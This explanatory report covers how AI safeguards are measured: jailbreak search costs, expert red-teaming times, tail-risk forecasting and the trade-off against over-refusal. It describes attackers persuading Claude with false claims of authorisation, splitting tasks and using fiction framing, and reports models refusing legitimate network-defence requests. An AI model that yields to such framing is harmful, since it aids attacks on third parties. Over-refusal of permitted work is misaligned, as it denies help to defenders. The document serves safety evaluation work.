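A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72.

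| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, so an attacker with the same judgement as the expert would need to try only one or two combinations instead of about 16. The two sets tended to succeed against the same models and in the same domains (their success rates had a correlation of 0.93). Random search therefore seems to be a good guide to where an expert will succeed, at least against models that random search can break.

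The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test, so the good results aren't limited to one release. Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than its predecessor under random search. The results don't cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November.

### Biology and the judge's mistakes

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Filters probably explain much of this. When Timm and colleagues sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, all four services blocked at least 80% of them before the model wrote anything. Google's service blocked almost nothing in the other domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had universal jailbreaks in every one of those domains.

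The judge's errors probably make the counts in the table too low. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. At those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to flag 75%.

In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes. If that rate applied to every jailbreak, the judge would mark one that always worked as successful on only about 67% of requests, and it would not count as universal. Meeting the threshold was still possible, since ten of the expert's combinations did so in biology on Grok 4.3. But finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

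### Three prices for the same weakness

The $58 and $278 are the total spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one and wants to be confident that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for someone who takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, enough to have an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time as better than one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

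$$\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times D$$

Here *c̄* is the average price of a request, *s̄* is the average chance that a combination passes the eight-request screen, and |*V*| is the number of combinations. *w<sub>v</sub>* is the chance that combination *v* passes both tests, so the fraction is the expected number of combinations the attacker tries. The factor *D* raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other. This adjustment is debatable, because an attacker who picks at random is as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones.

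| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

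FAR.AI's announcement puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, using the simple average. The same weakness costs the careful attacker $206 and one who skips the screen $954. The models' ranking by cost is much more stable than the costs themselves. Timm and colleagues varied the screen, the 75% threshold and the length of the final test, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

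### Where the $14,200 comes from

With no universal jailbreaks, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three and replace the sum with 3. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. A total of $14,200 then works out to about $43 per combination, or 41 cents for each of its 103 requests.

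The $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend much less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, one attacker in ten would succeed within 35 tries, for about $1,500. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k".

The bound also appears to include the cost of the full 103-request test for nearly every combination. It stays around $14,000 whether the attacker screens with no requests, one or 30, although screening cuts the cost of breaking the weaker models by a factor of about five to eleven. An attacker who dropped each failed combination after eight requests would spend about $1,100 on the same 333 combinations. That is still more than any screened cost for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro outside biology, so the ranking would not change. But the gap between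 the strongest and weakest models would be closer to tenfold than to the hundredfold in FAR.AI's announcement.

The same bound appears for biology on all four models, so it evidently doesn't reflect each model's own prices and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. The bound also doesn't mean that working combinations are scarce, since 0.3% of the 100 million possible jailbreaks would be 300,000. The counts are better evidence than the dollar figure because the same 1,500 combinations included hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models and none for the other two.

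### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute measures effort by how long its own specialists take to break a model. Unlike FAR.AI's software, they can change their approach as they go. Davies gave these approximate times in December 2025.

| What differs | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Subject, on the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
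| Provider, among the latest models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The specialists broke every model they tested, but the time they needed rose from ten minutes for the older model to several hours for the newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. Part of the increase arose because the specialists already knew a public attack that worked on the older model, so they did almost no searching, whereas they had to search for hours to break the newer one.

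Davies credits the improvement to companies' investment in defences, such as separate classifiers, and not to smarter models. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Companies have concentrated on a narrow set of dangerous subjects, so a model might take five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on anything else. This helps explain why a developer's report can describe strong safeguards while people on social media post toxic answers from the same model.

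The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, which is similar to the slower times above. The article doesn't say whether the method worked on many requests, so it may not have been a universal jailbreak.

Davies calls time a rough metric. A jailbreak that takes six hours for a team with two years of practice could take a beginner weeks, and the team's methods improve along with the defences. So even if the team's time stays the same from one year to the next, models could have become much harder for everyone else to break.

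Expert hours and FAR.AI's dollar figure aren't interchangeable. At $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200, far less than FAR.AI's $14,200. The two tests used different models and different standards of success, but the comparison shows why the cost of a random search isn't the minimum cost of breaking a model.

### The chance of success in one attempt

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures how often a single attack attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the success rates for biological weapons were 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's rate for chemical weapons was 1.4%, so an attacker would need about 71 independent attempts on average to get one answer. The rate doesn't show whether the attacker would then have to start again for the next question.

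Suppose two models both have a 3% chance of breaking on each attempt. On Model E, 3% of jailbreaks work on every request and the rest never work. On Model F, every jailbreak works on 3% of attempts.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break in one attempt | 3% | 3% |
| Average attempts for one answer | 33 | 33 |
| Average attempts for answers to 50 different questions | 82 | 1,667 |

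Model E has universal jailbreaks. An attacker finds one after about 33 attempts and then gets the other 49 answers with one attempt each. Model F has none, so the attacker must keep retrying for every answer, which also gives the provider more chances to notice and close the account. A test of the attacker's search effort would rank F far above E, while the tracker would give them the same score. The single-attempt rate is more useful to a provider that wants to know how often a stray jailbreak from its general traffic will work.

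Gray Swan's public contests also show that a success rate per attempt is a poor guide to how individual attackers fare. In results covering 26 models, 4,508 red teamers sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them broke a model. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, and at a 2.8% chance per message, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Those who never succeeded must have sent far fewer messages, been much less skilled, or both.

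### Why a measured cost can mislead

A model may seem unbreakable only because it wasn't tested against the attacks that would break it. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues list it among the adaptive methods they left out of their tests. Their results are good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist fixed combinations of known techniques, but do not show how long the models would withstand a search that adapts to each refusal.

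The effort needed to break a model also changes after the test. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it without searching. The public jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took almost no effort to find. Patches make a model harder to break again. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Providers also adjust their filters without announcing it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its biological safety test changed from one day to the next. An estimate of effort from July may therefore be wrong by November, even if the model still has the same name.

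Evaluators who sell testing or protection have an interest in the results, because alarming findings can bring them customers and good scores for their own products can help sales. Gray Swan's tracker includes a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", alongside models from companies that could be Gray Swan's customers or competitors. The firm keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but makes the scores harder for outsiders to check. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it also does red teaming for leading developers. It published its cost formula and the judge's error rates, which let readers find some of the problems described above.

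There is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. Until there is one, a finding deserves more trust when evaluators with different methods and funding agree on it. For example, FAR.AI, using random search, and the AI Security Institute, using specialists, both found that biological safeguards were much harder to break than most others.

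## Why rare unsafe outputs matter once a model is deployed

A service that produces one unsafe output per million requests and handles 100 million requests a day will produce about 100 unsafe outputs a day, or 36,500 a year. The expected number is *Np* for *N* requests and a rate *p* of unsafe outputs. If the outputs are independent, the daily count will usually be between 80 and 120.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests but answers the rest unsafely, it produces an average of one unsafe output per million requests. A service that handles a million requests a day would then average one unsafe output a day, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

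### What the count leaves out

The same 100 outputs could be a nuisance or a disaster. Suppose unsafe outputs of kind *k* occur at rate *p<sub>k</sub>*, each has a chance *u<sub>k</sub>* of leading to harm, and the harm has size *d<sub>k</sub>*. Then

$$\text{expected harm}=N\sum_k p_k\,u_k\,d_k$$

Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs in a day. Ninety-nine are insults that each do one unit of harm. The other gives working instructions for a weapon, with a one in 1,000 chance that someone uses them to do a million units of harm. That one output accounts for about 91% of the expected harm, and halving the number of insults would reduce the total by less than 5%.

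The chance of harm depends on who gets the output. The recipients aren't a random sample of users, because the model gives weapon instructions mainly to people who ask for them. Most people who ask a forbidden question out of curiosity will do nothing with the answer, but those who retry after a refusal are probably more determined than those who give up.

The risk from an unsafe answer also depends on whether the recipient can get more. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might complete a long project with 100 such answers, but 100 strangers with one answer each would not.

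### Rates measured in real use

OpenAI has measured how often its models give disallowed answers in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. An automatic grader checked the model's last response in each one. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, with the number of disallowed responses each would mean per day on a service that gives 100 million responses a day.

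| Kind of response | Per 100,000 responses | Per day at 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15,900 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 11,400 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 5,200 |
| Support for extremism | 4.6 | 4,600 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 3,700 |

The rates are shares of all responses, most of which answer harmless requests. They leave out business customers and users who don't share their data, so the last column is only an illustration. At rates this low, four false positives per 100,000 responses could account for every flag in the self-harm row.

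The study shows that changes in a model's unsafe rate on test prompts can differ greatly from changes in real use. OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. On the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the unsafe rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, but in real use it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. On the extremism prompts, both models had an unsafe rate of zero, while the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

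To predict such rates before a release, Williams and colleagues take recent conversations, delete the old model's last response and have the new model write another. The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least that much, the predictions got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while claiming to search. Overall, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the old model's rates would stay the same.

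Replaying conversations can't reveal the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, so a failure that occurs once in a million requests is five times too rare to detect.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from failures that a small test would probably miss. They start from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it is unsafe. Two requests that were both refused can have very different elicitation probabilities, so even a test with no unsafe answers contains information about risk.

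They first convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

A higher score means a higher risk. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22 and one half has 0.37.

Next, they look only at the ten highest scores in the test. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of requests that score above *ψ*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at the top end:

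$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten points and extend the line. Among *n* requests, the highest score should be near the level that one request in *n* exceeds, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_{\max}\approx e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

The original paper prints the first formula with a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the version given here.

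Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 requests puts one request in 100 above an elicitation probability of one in a million, and one request in 1,000 above a probability of one in 10,000. Then *a* is about −5.68 and *b* is about −19.5, which gives the following forecast.

| Requests | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
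| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 100 million | 30% |

No request in the test is likely to have produced an unsafe answer, but the worst of 100 million similar requests should get an unsafe answer about 30% of the time. The misprinted sign would change the forecast for 100,000 requests from 1.7% to 99.6%.

The same line also gives the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold, and the chance of at least one unsafe answer across all requests when each gets one response. That chance can be high even if no single request is very risky.

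### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They did this for two Claude models and the versions of those models without safety training.

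The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share was 86% when results from 900 requests were used to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed very badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

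Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term, and the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers who adapt to refusals break this assumption, and so do users who find new uses for a model. The forecasts also covered deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to 100 million means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they couldn't check it.

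Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method's forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tested. They used real prompts from chatbot users that a filter had marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word.

This is partly because the line may bend beyond the test data. A worse problem arises when deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply, a test of a million prompts probably contains none, while a deployment of ten billion contains about 100. Forecasters can't detect these prompts from the scores of the others. For each substance, Jones and colleagues used requests that one model generated from a single instruction. These requests were probably more alike than real traffic, which would make forecasting easier.

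Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model until its worst failures fall on the forecast line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

To forecast from elicitation probabilities, an evaluator first has to measure them, and a chance of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of responses to measure directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers often, and then correct for the alteration. If *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers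 is

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer is 0.5 × 1/10,000, or one in 20,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require this access.

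Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one rewording of a request for ways to demean someone raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Future requests can therefore carry a very different risk from past requests with similar meanings.

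They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared on both sides, which makes this an easier test than predicting the worst case for new kinds of request.

### How the stakes set the evidence required

A developer with a clean test result has to decide whether it is strong enough to justify a release. Kaur derives the answer from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the probability, after the test, that the model has an unacceptable harm rate, and *P*<sub>0</sub> the probability that its rate is acceptable. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *P*<sub>1</sub> times the cost of a missed failure. Delaying it has an expected cost of *P*<sub>0</sub> times the cost of a needless delay. If a missed failure costs *L*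 times as much as a delay, release is the cheaper choice when

$$\frac{P_1}{P_0}\le\frac1L$$

The test multiplies the earlier odds, *O*<sub>0</sub>, by its likelihood ratio Λ, so it has to achieve

$$\Lambda\le\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

If a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the developer starts with even odds that the model's failure rate is acceptable, a test with no failures must raise those odds a hundredfold to justify release. By Kaur's sample sizes, which treat half the unacceptable rate as acceptable, the test needs 915 requests if the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

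The required sample grows with the logarithm of *L*, so raising the stakes increases it slowly. Making a missed failure 10,000 times as bad as a delay only doubles the sample, to about 1,830 requests at a rate of 1 in 100, while making the failure 100 times rarer multiplies the sample by about 100. Earlier evidence can reduce the sample. A developer who starts with odds of nine to one that the model is acceptable needs about 480 requests instead of 915.

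Under this rule, a developer who insisted on no unsafe answers in 915 requests would reject nearly every acceptable model, because a model with the acceptable rate of 1 in 200 would pass only about 1% of the time. A better plan is to keep testing after an unsafe answer. At these rates, each unsafe answer doubles the odds that the model is unacceptable, and about 138 more safe answers cancel it out. An acceptable model would then need about 3,000 requests on average to reach the hundredfold shift in the odds.

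The developer also has to decide whether half the rate is acceptable. On a service that gets 100,000 harmful requests a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means ten unsafe answers a day, and a rate of 1 in 20,000 means five. If five is still too many, the test should use a lower rate as the acceptable one.

### Documented misuse

The clearest public cases of harm after a jailbreak involve hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and were running defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. However, Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented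 login details, which slowed the attackers down.

In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, according to research by the company Gambit Security. The hacker told Claude the work was an authorised search for security flaws. Claude objected at first, then complied after the hacker gave it a detailed plan to follow. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in.

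Both attackers used methods described in earlier sections, including false claims of authority. They needed only a model that they could persuade with enough patience, even if it usually refused.

Such reports are a poor basis for estimating how often misuse happens. A provider can report only what it notices on its own service, and nobody keeps central logs of what people do with downloaded models. Someone who gets advice on fraud or poison may leave no traces, unlike a hacker, who leaves them on the victim's computers. The reports also rarely give the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a rate from them.

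Reports of misuse can also exaggerate the problem. An attacker who used a chatbot might have succeeded without it, and the user of a banned account might never have harmed anyone. Security companies and AI developers gain attention from dramatic cases.

### When a single answer can injure

A medical answer can harm the person who asked for it, even without an attacker. A 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't confirm what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning.

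This happened without a jailbreak, and it would not have counted as a failure in a refusal rate because the question looks harmless. A good response would have been to ask what the substitute was for.

Getting around a model's refusals can also harm people in a mental health crisis. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to The New York Times, ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help, but he learned to get around its safeguards by saying he was writing a story. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

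### What an unsafe answer adds to public knowledge

Critics of the concern about rare failures argue that most jailbroken answers repeat what anyone could find in a library or through a search engine. On this view, the relevant quantity is the harm the model adds:

$$\text{added harm}=\big[P(\text{success with the model})-P(\text{success without it})\big]\times\text{damage}$$

If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.1%, it adds only 0.1 percentage points. The argument that a model adds little risk is strong for single facts and weaker for long projects, where the model can choose among sources, fix mistakes and save time. In a spying campaign that used Claude, human hackers could have done much of what Claude did, but Claude let a small team attack many targets at once.

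Trials with volunteers have given mixed results. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. In a larger trial, published in February 2026, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Language models may help more with planning than with laboratory work. Both trials used models from 2025, so the results may understate how much current models help.

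Open-weight models make the objection stronger. An attacker who can download a model that a known jailbreak defeats nearly every time gains almost nothing from a closed model's rare failure, unless the closed model is more capable. Rare failures therefore matter most in the most capable models, and they matter less as open-weight models catch up.

### What other safeguards catch

A refusal is only one of several barriers. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to one harmful request in 1,000, and a filter misses one unsafe answer in 100. If the two fail independently, an unsafe answer reaches the user for one harmful request in 100,000. If jailbreaks that get past the model also get past the filter half the time, the rate is one in 2,000.

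A filter may also add little protection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. Adding the filter Llama Guard lowered the share of unsafe requests that Mistral's model accepted only from 28.0% to 25.5%, and raised the DeepSeek model's share from 18.1% to 20.1%. The commercial biology filters in the previous section did far better, so how much a filter helps depends on the filter and the subject.

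Providers can also monitor accounts and ban attackers, as Anthropic did in the spying case, but by then the group had already broken into some of its targets. Monitoring works better against slow, repeated misuse than against harm that needs only one answer, and providers can't monitor a model that someone runs at home. Some of the strongest barriers to harm are physical. Someone with correct instructions for a chemical weapon still has to buy and handle the materials, while someone with working attack code may need only an internet connection.

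### The cost of refusing more

A developer can reduce unsafe answers by making a model refuse more readily, but the model will then also refuse more people who have good reasons to ask. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

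| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| About making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| About analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| With a statement that the user had permission | 21.8% |

Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the statement from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to refuse requests with these claims because attackers make them too, as in both hacking cases above. The text alone doesn't show whether a request comes from a real defender, so a provider that wants to help defenders may have to check who they are in some other way.

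The 12.2% comes from phrase matching and includes vague answers as well as outright refusals. The models also date from 2024, and newer training methods that reward partial answers may have lowered the rate. Whatever the exact rate, Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can switch to tools that never refuse, while defenders often have to use the ones their employer approves.

Defences that block the most unsafe requests can also make a model refuse many safe ones. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, making Google's Gemma-2-9B examine each request before answering cut the share of unsafe requests it accepted from 11% to zero. It also made the model flatly refuse more than half of a set of safe requests that contained alarming words.

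Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small rise in over-refusal affects many people. Suppose a service gets 100 million requests a day, of which 100,000 are harmful. A stricter setting cuts the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 1% to 0.5%, but raises the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0.1% to 0.3%. This change prevents 500 unsafe answers a day and refuses about 200,000 more harmless requests, or 400 for each unsafe answer prevented. That would be a bad trade if the unsafe answers were mostly insults, and probably a good one if even a few of them would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can improve the trade by applying the stricter setting only to subjects where one answer could do great damage.
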